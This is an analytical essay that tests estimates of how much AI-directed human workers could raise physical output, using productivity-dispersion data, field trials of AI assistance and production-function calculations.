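If he is right, the conversion will have taken almost two years from announcement to volume production. That is far shorter than the commenter's 20 years but about twice what Shulman allows for the whole transition. Tesla has no superhuman engineers, so its timeline serves as a baseline. Some of its delays come from problems with hand design and the robot's durability, which very capable AI might solve quickly. The suppliers' lack of capacity would take longer to fix.

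### What Shulman said in 2024

Shulman discussed the subject again a year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), and didn't change his main numbers. He referred back to the 2023 interview for the transition from human to robot labor. He now put the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000, up from about $50,000, and still expected each robot to earn back its cost in well under a year. He had earlier estimated that hand motions were about 10 percent of work, but now said only that most wages don't pay for lifting and physical motion. The later interview therefore doesn't add a second estimate of how many robots a converted industry could make.

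Shulman gives a better explanation of why AI-directed workers would speed up construction. He says companies that make complex products have grown by 30 to 50 percent a year for many years, and could grow faster. Chipmakers hold back because a new factory is a ruinous investment if demand falls. They also struggle to find trained staff, although untrained people are plentiful. A boom would remove the worry about demand, and AI coaching would remove much of the need for training, with people "basically providing arms and legs to AIs" until there were enough robots. He thinks this arrangement would allow an enormous economic expansion even if no one ever built capable robots.

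Shulman expects the machinery to double in months. He also said a skeptic who believed that robots and solar panels were already close to their technical limits could argue for a doubling time of one, two or even four years. He finds this hard to defend, given how much both technologies have improved. If the skeptic were right, people's manual labor would stay valuable for many years after the first large wave of robots.

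## How does Forethought reach a tenfold rise in physical output?

Shulman took his productivity gain from a comparison of incomes around the world. Davidson and Hadshar make a narrower comparison, between workers in the same job and between firms in the same industry. They assume that AI direction could bring most workers and firms close to the level of the best, and they add the office workers who would move to physical jobs. Their estimate is the product of three factors:

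| Factor | Increase in output | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | Differences between workers in the same job |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 times | Differences between firms in the same industry |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | Judgment |
| Product | 12 times, which they round to about 10 | |

Davidson and Hadshar warn that they are less confident than usual in their note's methods and conclusions. Multiplying the lowest figures from the ranges in their footnotes gives a 5.4-fold rise, and multiplying the highest gives a 14-fold rise. They also think AI might make people better than today's best workers, but none of the three factors includes this.

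### More productive workers

Davidson and Hadshar begin with the pay of American laborers, which varies twofold, from $13 to $26 an hour. Pay depends on region and seniority as well as skill, so records of what workers produce are stronger evidence.

Such records usually describe the spread between workers by its standard deviation. If output follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of workers fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter found in 1983 that the standard deviation in a selection of mostly manual jobs was about 20 percent of mean output. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI could bring the average worker up by three standard deviations:

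1 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.6 times mean output

They get a higher figure, 1.9, from a British warehouse. *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023) studied 540 people who unpacked and stored deliveries for a large retailer. The warehouse's system timed 2.6 million of these jobs over 230 days, so the researchers could separate the worker's effect from those of the product and the hour. The lasting differences between workers had a standard deviation of 0.22 in natural logarithms, and e^(3 × 0.22) is about 1.9.

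Three standard deviations is a very demanding target, since only about one worker in 740 is that productive. (Davidson and Hadshar put this worker at the 99.97th percentile, but the correct figure is the 99.87th.) Sheveleva and colleagues also report a ratio of 1.9, but their ratio compares a worker at the 90th percentile with one at the 10th. An average worker who rose to the 90th percentile would produce only 30 to 40 percent more.

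The spread also depends on the job. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) corrected earlier data for measurement error, which makes workers look more different than they are. It found standard deviations of about 19 percent of mean output in simple jobs, 32 percent in moderately complex jobs and 48 percent in highly complex ones. Raising average workers by three standard deviations would therefore multiply their output by about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. Building robots and factories takes electricians and machinists as well as people who move boxes, so a factor of 2 is reasonable if AI can bring everyone to that level. Some of the extra spread in complex jobs presumably comes from knowledge and judgment, which AI could supply.

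In the warehouse, differences between products explained over half the variation in speed, while differences between workers explained about 12 percent. The average worker was 4.6 times as fast with easy products as with difficult ones. An AI manager could do little to speed up work on the difficult products, because someone still has to unpack them. It could gain some speed by matching workers to the products they handle best, since the data suggest that these differ from worker to worker.

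All these figures describe people who already do the job. Office workers who switched to manual work would probably vary more, because no employer had selected them for it and many would start well below average. Coaching could help them a lot, but part of that gain would only bring them up to the level of existing workers.

### Better-run organizations

The largest factor is the one for firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive, and they settle on 3. They use two standard deviations here instead of three because AI could improve a firm's planning quickly but would be slower to improve its equipment without advanced robots.

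Forethought cites a paper on American manufacturing plants, the economist Chad Syverson's survey of productivity research, and a McKinsey report. The two ends of its range appear to come from different measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including the machines, materials and energy that a plant uses as well as labor.

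The productivity gap between plants depends heavily on the measure used. *Chaos Before Order* (Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the paper on plants, covers 86 American manufacturing industries. Within an industry, the plant at the 75th percentile produces 2.4 times as much per hour worked as the plant at the 25th, but only 1.7 times as much per unit of all inputs. Syverson found that the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th.

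These ratios can be converted into the lead of a plant two standard deviations above a typical one. If the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution, the 75th and 25th percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart, and the 90th and 10th are 2.56 apart:

Output per hour, Cunningham and colleagues: 2.4^(2/1.35) ≈ 3.7
Output per unit of all inputs, Cunningham and colleagues: 1.7^(2/1.35) ≈ 2.2
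Output per unit of all inputs, Syverson: 1.92^(2/2.56) ≈ 1.7

The highest and lowest results match the ends of Davidson and Hadshar's range, so their factor of 3 lies much closer to the figure for output per hour. That figure includes the effect of equipment, since a plant with twice as many machines per worker will produce more per hour even with mediocre management. AI could help every plant adopt the best plant's schedule, but someone would have to build more machines before every plant could have more of them per worker.

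Output per hour also depends on what a plant buys from others. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022) calculates a plant's output from the total value of its shipments. By this measure, a plant that assembles ready-made modules has higher output per hour than one that makes the modules itself. The whole economy cannot raise its output per hour this way, because some plants still have to make the modules.

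Davidson and Hadshar chose two standard deviations partly to allow for equipment that AI can't quickly improve, but a factor of 3 still includes much of the equipment's effect. Output per unit of all inputs seems to me the better measure when machines are scarce. It would make the firm factor about 2 and the product of all the factors 8.

### How much of the gap between plants could AI close?

Management explains only part of the gap in measured output between plants that use the same measured inputs. Statisticians rarely know how many physical units a plant makes, so they divide its revenue by a price index for the whole industry. A plant that charges more than its competitors therefore appears to produce more. Price differences can't explain the whole gap, though, because large gaps remain in industries with uniform products even after economists adjust for each plant's prices.

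Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, argued that the productivity gap between plants also depends on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Where switching is hard, an inefficient plant can survive for years. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible causes: management skill, innovation, research spending, the quality of workers and machines, regulation, and the cost of adjusting a plant to new conditions.

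In the third part of his series, Binder tries to estimate how much of the gap AI could close. Using the same government statistics, he estimates that a plant at the 90th percentile makes 40 to 50 percent more from its inputs than the average plant. He then uses work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that management practices, research, computer spending and workers' education together account for about a third of the spread between plants. Binder assumes that AI could substitute for all four. He attributes the rest to pricing, location and errors in the data, none of which AI could copy from one plant to another.

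Closing a third of a 40 to 50 percent gap raises manufacturing output by about 12 percent, and Binder assumes a 10 percent gain outside manufacturing. His firm factor is therefore about 1.1, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's 3.

| How the firm factor is calculated | Factor |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, two standard deviations up | 3.7 |
| Davidson and Hadshar's choice | 3 |
| Output per unit of all inputs, two standard deviations up | 1.7 to 2.2 |
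| Binder: output per unit of all inputs, up to the 90th percentile | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Binder: the third of that gap that AI could close | 1.1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of a less exceptional target plant, but more comes from the one-third share. Applying that share to 3.7, the top of Davidson and Hadshar's range, would reduce it to about 1.5.

Binder's figure could still be too low for Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, because the one-third share describes management as people practice it now. An AI that tracked every worker and part in real time might run a plant better than any existing manager, and plant statistics cannot show how much better. They also can't show cause and effect, because well-managed plants usually differ from their rivals in other ways. Trials that change how a firm works test the effect of management more directly.

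Some of the gap comes from firms that are still learning what works. Cunningham and colleagues found that when many new plants opened in a high-tech industry, differences in total factor productivity widened over the next two years while average productivity fell. Productivity then rose over the following four years. They attribute this pattern to new firms trying different methods, after which the successful firms grow and the others close. AI might shorten this process by spreading good methods as soon as one plant discovers them. But a rush of new robot makers could lower average productivity at first, just when demand for robots is greatest.

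### Do the factors overlap?

The worker factor and the firm factor partly overlap, because firms do well partly by employing good people, but multiplying the two treats them as separate. The plant statistics count a novice's hour the same as a master machinist's, so a plant with better workers appears to be a better plant. If AI made all workers equally good, that part of the firm's lead would disappear.

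Fox and Smeets (2011) tested for this overlap in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?* Firms in the same industry can differ in measured productivity by a factor of 3. The gap between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles shrank when they accounted for workers' schooling, experience, time at the firm and pay, so the overlap is real. If a fifth of the best firms' lead (in logarithms) came from better workers, the firm factor would fall from 3 to 2.4 and the product from 12 to just under 10. Davidson and Hadshar's rounding would allow for an overlap of that size, but not for the problem with equipment as well.

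Forethought cites no data for its factor for additional manual workers. It writes only that the move from office work "could easily be another 2X", which is much more cautious than Shulman's tenfold increase in manual labor. Doubling the manual workforce would double output only if the new workers also had tools, materials and somewhere to work.

The next table keeps this factor at 2 and changes the others one at a time, with each row including the changes above it.

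| Assumption | Workers | Firms | More workers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Firm gap uses output per unit of all inputs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Average worker reaches only the 90th percentile | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| AI closes only Binder's share of the firm gap | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.9 |

In the last row, most of the increase comes from the extra workers, and AI direction adds only about 40 percent. I think that is too pessimistic for an AI far more capable than any manager, but it shows how much the tenfold estimate depends on the firm factor.

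### Could the best workers be much better than the data show?

The researcher David Manheim made the opposite criticism, that the estimate may be too low. He argued that Davidson and Hadshar assume a normal distribution, which rules out a fat tail, meaning a small number of workers who are many times better than the average. Todd replied that the studies he had seen usually find normally distributed output, even when they measure it objectively. He agreed that these studies might understate the true spread by missing effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

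Manheim answered that the result depends on what researchers count. Cooks vary little in the number of dishes they prepare, whereas outcomes such as profit margins or citations have fat tails. Manual workers can make only so many items in a day, but they may differ much more in quality, consistency and how well their work scales up.

More consistent work could raise output substantially. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 assembly steps and one bad step ruins it. Workers who get each step right 99.9 percent of the time would produce a good machine only 37 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, the share rises to 90 percent, so they would produce almost two and a half times as many good machines without working faster. The gain is smaller in real factories, which catch and repair many errors.

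Davidson doubted that manual workers already in the top tenth could still improve enormously in quality and consistency. He was also unsure that even ideal coaching would raise people who are unproductive today to the top 0.1 percent. This doubt weakens his own estimate, which uses three standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the top 0.1 percent. He thought the spread could be much larger if AI redesigned factories from scratch, and concluded that the uncertainty was greater than he had realized. He asked Manheim for evidence of fat tails among manual workers, but Manheim had none and suspected that the usual statistics would not reveal them.

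In a footnote to a separate calculation about robots, Davidson and Hadshar cite research that measured performance in dollars. It found that workers one, two and three standard deviations above the median were worth 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker. A worker factor of 25 would raise the estimate from tenfold to 150-fold. But dollars measure the value of an outcome, which is where Manheim expects fat tails, and nothing in the warehouse or the mostly manual jobs resembles that pattern.

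The evidence for fat tails is better for firms. *Measuring productivity dispersion*, by Yang, Heinrich and colleagues, finds fat tails in value added per worker, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services, divided by its workforce. Some firms have negative values. The best-fitting distribution has, in theory, an infinite standard deviation, so the productivity level "two standard deviations above average" depends on which extreme firms happen to be in the sample. Very high value added may also reflect a profitable brand or a lack of competitors, which better factory management would not spread to other firms.

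### Would the gains be larger in low-wage countries?

Another commenter on the forum version of the piece pointed out that Davidson and Hadshar compare people doing similar work in a single country, and that the gap between countries is much wider. A company could hire many low-skilled workers in India and use cheap, abundant AI to train and direct them, making them very productive at low wages. The commenter expected a gain of more than tenfold once other countries were included, but suspected that weak institutions might be the real obstacle there. The country leading in AI might also share it with only a few allies.

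Davidson partly agreed. He said the estimate makes more sense for the United States and might be too conservative elsewhere, but that something other than workers' ability may limit output in poorer countries. He also wasn't sure AI instruction alone could bring workers to the level of the best.

The objection holds for individual workers, but it changes the world total less than it might seem. Countries with low productivity produce a small share of today's goods, so even a large multiplier adds a limited amount. If a country that makes 2 percent of the world's goods increased its output twentyfold, world production would rise by 38 percent. Low-wage countries could matter more for the number of workers they supply, if equipment and materials reached them.

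### Factories take time to build

To estimate how fast automated factories could multiply, Davidson and Hadshar cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. The worker and firm factors together make 6, but Davidson and Hadshar judge that a cut that large "seems aggressive" because new factories are difficult to build quickly.

The same caution should apply while people still do the physical work. Better management can get more from existing plants, but a tenfold rise in all physical output would also require many new ones. As a commenter noted, metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers could not add much there. If output per worker rises 2 to 4 times instead of 6, and the workforce still doubles, total output rises 4 to 8 times. Davidson and Hadshar do not make this calculation, but it follows from their judgment about factories and probably summarizes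 their evidence more fairly than a tenfold rise does.

Forethought says little about timing. The summary on the forum version gives "within a few years" for the tenfold rise, but neither version includes a calculation of how long it would take. If the rise took three years, physical output would have to grow 2.15-fold every year. American fighter production grew faster than that during the Second World War, but planes were a small part of the economy, and their makers could take workers, metal and factory space from other industries. If all physical output had to rise at once, the only large reserve would be office workers, who would add labor but not factory space.

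## How much have management and AI guidance raised productivity in trials?

The gap between average and excellent firms shows how much room there is to improve, but only a trial can measure how much of that gap good advice closes. The best-known trial in firms began in 2008, when Nicholas Bloom and other economists sent management consultants into cotton-weaving plants near Mumbai. They published their first results in 2013. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial and what the economists found when they returned in 2017.

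### Better management in Indian textile plants

The trial covered 28 plants at 17 family-owned firms, which had about 270 employees on average. Every plant received a month of diagnosis and a list of recommendations. Consultants then spent four more months helping a randomly chosen group introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Most of these plants already recorded quality defects, for example, but fewer than a third checked the records daily, and none had a standard system for acting on them.

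Output in the plants that got the extra help rose 9.4 percent relative to the others. They scrapped less cloth, and their looms broke down less often. Total factor productivity rose more, by 16.6 percent, because the plants also held less inventory and spent less labor mending fabric. Profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 a year per plant. The consulting cost about $250,000 per firm, according to PEDL (2017), a research program on business in poor countries.

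A 16.6 percent gain is a good return on consulting, but it is far below Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 3 for better-run firms. Tripling productivity would take about seven such gains, compounded.

The plants adopted only some of the advice, so full adoption might have achieved more. They started with about a quarter of the 38 practices in place. The group with extra help added 38 percentage points and the control group 12, a difference of 26 points. Going from a quarter of the practices to all of them would be a rise of 75 points, or 2.9 times that difference. If every practice were worth the same, the gain would be

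1.166^2.9 ≈ 1.6 times the original productivity

Even this is probably too high, because the owners favored the practices that were easiest to introduce or seemed to pay off soonest. American plants would gain less, since they already use many of these practices. Binder's firm factor of 1.1, calculated from quite different data, fits the trial much better than a factor of 3.

By 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The control plants had dropped some too, so the gap between the groups was still about 20 percentage points. Labor productivity was 35 percent higher in treated firms than in control firms. This figure is less reliable than the earlier ones because the economists could not afford to collect weekly output records again and had to estimate productivity indirectly. It may also be a poor guide to total production. According to a summary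 published by the World Bank, treated firms had a rising number of looms per employee. If looms are scarce, a plant that needs fewer weavers per loom frees people for other jobs but makes no more cloth.

AI could have prevented some of the backsliding. Plants tended to drop practices when a manager left or the directors got busy, and an AI adviser would still have been available at those times. It would also cost far less than $250,000. But the main obstacle was persuading the owners, and more intelligent advice would not have removed it. According to Harvard Business Review (2012), the consultants taught "nothing cutting-edge or sophisticated," and only 17 of the 66 manufacturers invited accepted the free help. Many directors who accepted were skeptical at first, so the consultants often had to start with easy changes in one part of the factory. Good practices spread to other plants in the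 same firm, but hardly at all to other firms.

### AI advice at a desk

The evidence on AI advice is strongest for office work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience.

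*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomized experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant made support agents faster and raised their customer ratings, with the largest gains among the weaker agents, but it didn't reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem. The top fifth of agents got worse ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because the assistant disrupted the way they worked.

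These results support the idea that AI can pass on the methods of good workers to weaker ones, but not the idea that it makes good workers much better. They also come from jobs in which the AI can read the whole conversation and its suggestion can go straight to the customer, whereas on a building site someone still has to carry the suggestion out. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the 156 work tasks in its survey data took less time with AI, but the few that took longer mainly involved physical coordination and customer complaints.

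### Novices in a laboratory

The largest hands-on trial took place in a biology laboratory in summer 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous biology. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received goals but no instructions or training on the equipment.

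AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The differences on the five individual tasks were not significant either, although the AI group did better on four. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference.

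Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have done nothing or more than doubled the success rate. The main outcome was inconclusive because so few people completed the sequence. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

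The result was well below the expectations of subject experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the sequence, against 12 percent without it. They had some reason for optimism, since OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Much of that knowledge was never used in the lab. The models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because written instructions can't show how to handle a dish of cells the way a video can. An AI that watched through a headset and demonstrated each movement might have helped much more.

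### Guidance through a headset

*WeldAR* (2026) is a small test of that idea in welding. Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues built a headset into a welding helmet and tracked the torch's movement. The display showed learners when their speed, angles or distance from the metal strayed outside the ranges experts had set. Twenty-four complete beginners trained with both the headset and instructional videos, in random order, in sessions lasting about 90 minutes overall.

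People who started with the headset improved 2.7 times as fast during training as those who started with videos. They also welded better in the first unaided test, so they had learned something beyond following the display. The improvement came from two of the four skills, travel speed and the angle of the torch to the work. In the unaided tests, guidance had no significant effect on how far learners held the torch from the metal. Some participants found the display overwhelming or the headset tiring.

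Xu and colleagues measured technique, so their results can't be converted into good welds per hour. They also compared the headset with videos, not with a human instructor. The headset's practical value may still be large, because instructors are scarce and can't easily see or talk to a learner in a welding booth. If many office workers had to learn a trade at once, faster training would matter more than a small productivity gain among experienced workers.

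*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants assembled surgical instruments significantly faster with a headset than with the usual paper manual. They also liked seeing one step at a time. In both headset trials, people had written the correct procedure beforehand. Neither trial tested whether an AI could work out what to do in a factory it had never seen.

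### Robot dogs

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees without much robotics experience spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, could use the company's AI model, Claude. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361, almost exactly twice as long. The Claude team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball on its own.

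This is the only result here that reaches Davidson and Hadshar's factor for workers, but it is weak support. The experiment compared two teams on one day. Most of the work was programming, and Claude helped most with connecting computers to the robot's sensors. The team without Claude was faster at some parts, including writing the program to steer the robot. Anthropic points out that its employees use Claude every day, so working without it may have hurt that team more than it would hurt other people.

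The experiment shows how quickly such results go out of date. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. For a second *Project Fetch* report, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, which finished the same four in under ten minutes, 19 times as fast as the people with Claude. A researcher only had to plug in a laptop, enter the first prompt and approve each step. Ten months of progress had removed nearly all the time people spent on programming, but the new model also failed to fetch the ball because it could not control the robot's nudges precisely enough.

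### Can AI plan the work of a machine shop?

AI-directed labor also depends on the AI giving workers correct instructions. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) argued that AI often lacked the knowledge to do so. Karvonen, an AI researcher who has machined prototype parts for rocket engines, had tested leading models on a basic manufacturing task since GPT-4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at reading the images, but every model still failed at the physical reasoning.

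Later models do somewhat better. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and cofounder of Amodo, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 the drawings for two simple parts and asked for a full plan to make each on a lathe. He scored each plan on 30 to 50 points. The models usually put the steps in the right order, and they always rejected a piece of metal that was slightly too short to hold safely. Some plans for the first part would have worked, but none of the plans for the second, more complicated part would have. Asking the models to check their own plans didn't help.

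The two tests used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much the models improved. Andy explains that a nearly perfect plan isn't good enough because forgetting to support the far end of the part can make every later measurement wrong. An experienced machinist would probably notice the missing step, but an office worker in the first week of a new job would not. Opus 4.6 is one version older than the model that programmed the robot dog by itself, so this result may not hold for long.

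### Measured effects and assumed multipliers

The table lists each effect next to the relevant factor, which is 2 for better workers and 3 for better-run firms. A multiplier of 1 means no change.

| Trial | Measured multiplier | Assumed factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues: output of textile plants | 1.09 | 3 (firms) |
| The same plants: total factor productivity | 1.17 | 3 (firms) |
| The same firms: labor productivity after eight years | 1.35 | 3 (firms) |
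| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: all support agents, desk work | 1.15 | 2 (workers) |
| The same study: less skilled and newer agents | 1.30 | 2 (workers) |
| Hong and colleagues: completing the core laboratory sequence | 0.79 (range 0.24 to 2.62) | 2 (workers) |
| The same trial: success on a typical task | 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62) | 2 (workers) |
| Anthropic: speed of programming a robot dog | 2.0 | 2 (workers) |
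| Xu and colleagues: welding | Better technique, output not measured | 2 (workers) |

Multiplying the gain in total factor productivity by the central estimate for a typical laboratory task gives 1.17 × 1.42 ≈ 1.7, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's 2 × 3 = 6. If the number of manual workers also doubled, as they assume, output would rise 3.3-fold instead of 12-fold. However, the laboratory figure is for beginners, while the factor of 2 is for raising the average existing worker to the level of the very best. None of the physical trials tested AI on experienced manual workers, and the office studies suggest that experienced workers would gain less than beginners.

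There are good reasons to expect larger productivity gains from future AI. The support agents used a tool from the GPT-3 family, and the laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Most of the hands-on trials were also very short, and people may need time to learn to work with AI. The support agents followed more of their tool's suggestions over the months.

The trials also changed little about how work was organized. The laboratory participants had to stop and ask for help, and each member of the Claude team used a separate copy of the model, which did not coordinate the team. No trial in the table tested the real-time coordination that Davidson and Hadshar imagine, which could achieve much more than a chatbot on a laptop.

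Better AI is a less convincing reason to expect larger gains than in the textile trial, where skilled human consultants already gave sound advice. To get close to a factor of 3, AI would have to do something the consultants couldn't, such as run the plant itself, and owners would have to allow that. They might do so during a boom in demand, because a badly run plant would then lose far more profit than the Mumbai weavers did.

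Other features of the trials make the effects look larger than they would be across the economy. The firms in the textile trial had volunteered, and Anthropic chose a task that was hard enough to fill a day but easy enough that any benefit from Claude would show. The type of task matters a great deal, because guidance saves only the time that people spend working out what to do or correcting mistakes. If that takes up a share *p* of the job, perfect guidance can raise output per hour by at most

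1 / (1 − *p*)

Doubling output would require *p* to be one half. That is easy to believe for a beginner struggling to connect to an unfamiliar robot, but much harder for a warehouse worker who unpacks boxes all day. AI could also teach workers to move faster, which the formula leaves out, but the human body would limit that gain.

Most of the hands-on trials also gave people everything they needed. The laboratory was fully equipped, and each welder had a booth, a torch and metal to practice on. Workers building up robot factories rapidly would have to share machines and wait for parts. The textile trial came closest to those conditions because its plants had to make more cloth largely with the looms they already had. Their output rose by only 9 percent.

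## What would extra workers add while factories and parts are scarce?

Office workers who moved into factories in large numbers would face a problem similar to that of the Mumbai weavers, who had good advice but a fixed number of looms. An accountant can learn to load a lathe by following instructions on a phone, but the factory still needs a lathe for the accountant to use. Davidson and Hadshar assume that doubling the number of manual workers would double output. This requires enough available people to double the workforce, and enough machines and parts for them to work with.

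### How many people could change jobs?

American manufacturers employed 12.7 million people in October 2026 and construction firms employed 8.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Many of them work at desks, so a count by occupation is more useful here.

| Occupation | People employed in the US, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Production | 8.2 million |
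| Construction and extraction | 7.8 million |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4.5 million |
| Transportation and material moving | 12.3 million |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.1 million |
| Services | 26.4 million |
| Sales | 13.9 million |
| Office and administrative support | 16.2 million |
| Management and professional | 73.8 million |

About 20.5 million Americans make, build or repair things. Only 7.1 million are unemployed, so doubling that workforce would mean drawing most of the new workers from other jobs. Office support, management and the professions employ 90 million people, including nurses and teachers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* puts health practitioners and educators at 12.2 percent of employment, or roughly 20 million people. If they all kept their jobs, moving three in ten of the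 remaining 70 million would be enough to double the manual workforce.

The people exist, but not all of them could do the work, since almost a quarter of employed Americans are 55 or older. They would also become available only as fast as employers handed their old jobs to AI. Countries where most people already do manual work have fewer office workers to move.

The same figures make Shulman's tenfold increase look out of reach. People who make, build and repair things are 12.5 percent of employed Americans, so their number would rise eightfold if everyone else joined them, but that would leave nobody to drive trucks, cook or look after patients. If transportation, farming and service jobs also count as physical work, 37 percent of employed Americans already do it, and their number could grow at most 2.7-fold.

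Binder's breakdown of the work in a self-expanding industrial economy implies a similar limit. Manual work makes up a third of the total, so if AI did the rest and the same people spent all their time on manual work, the supply of manual labor would triple.

Even a tripling assumes that AI can operate the machines and do the inspecting, another 14 percent of the labor, from the start. Binder would have AI do this through sensors and controls, which people must first install on a great many cranes, presses and forklifts. Until then, people would be needed for 47 percent of the labor, and the supply of manual labor would only about double. Binder also leaves out some tasks only because his economy has no human workers, but those tasks would remain in the human-labor phase. Davidson and Hadshar offered their factor of 2 as little more than a guess, but these figures support it as an estimate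 of how much more manual labor would be available.

### What a fixed stock of machines does to the gain

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs. In general form it is

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and vehicles), *L* is labor, and *A* stands for how well people organize the other two. Davidson and Hadshar's multiplication treats output as proportional to labor. That is correct only if each new worker gets as much equipment as the existing workers have.

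The most familiar production function is called Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

With a labor weight of 0.6, 1 percent more labor yields about 0.6 percent more output. Economists usually take this weight from labor's share of income. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts that share at 65 percent for American private business and 57 percent for makers of motor vehicles and parts.

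Cobb-Douglas is generous about how well people can stand in for machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this: if machines become 1 percent more expensive relative to labor, firms use about σ percent more labor per machine. Cobb-Douglas has an elasticity of 1. When the elasticity is zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs one driver per truck, and extra drivers add nothing. A more general formula allows for any value in between:

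*Y* = *A* × [0.4 × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *K* and *L* are multiples of today's amounts.

None of the four main analyses applies such a formula to AI-directed labor, but Davidson and Hadshar's factors can illustrate one. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times the labor. Better organization triples *A*, and the stock of machines stays the same.

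Simple product: 4 × 3 = 12
Cobb-Douglas: 4^0.6 × 3 ≈ 6.9
Elasticity of 0.5: 3 / (0.4 + 0.6/4) ≈ 5.5

The evidence favors the lower elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. With an elasticity below 1, an input that becomes very abundant earns a smaller share of income because the other inputs limit how much it can add. In a boom the elasticity could be lower still, since firms usually need years to change how many people they use per machine.

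The next table repeats the calculation with the less optimistic assumptions about workers and firms that the evidence on productivity gaps supports. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Simple product | Cobb-Douglas | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar's factors | 12 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Firm factor of 2 instead of 3 | 8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
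| Average worker reaches only the 90th percentile | 5.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Firm factor of 1.1 instead of 2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

With fixed machines, most of what remains of the tenfold estimate comes from better organization, the factor with the weakest support from trials. The extra workers add little. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the number of workers after their productivity has doubled raises output by 27 percent. Doubling the number again would add another 16 percent, and even an unlimited supply of workers could raise output only 2.5-fold, before any gain from organization. Whether 20 million or 60 million office workers change jobs therefore makes little difference to output.

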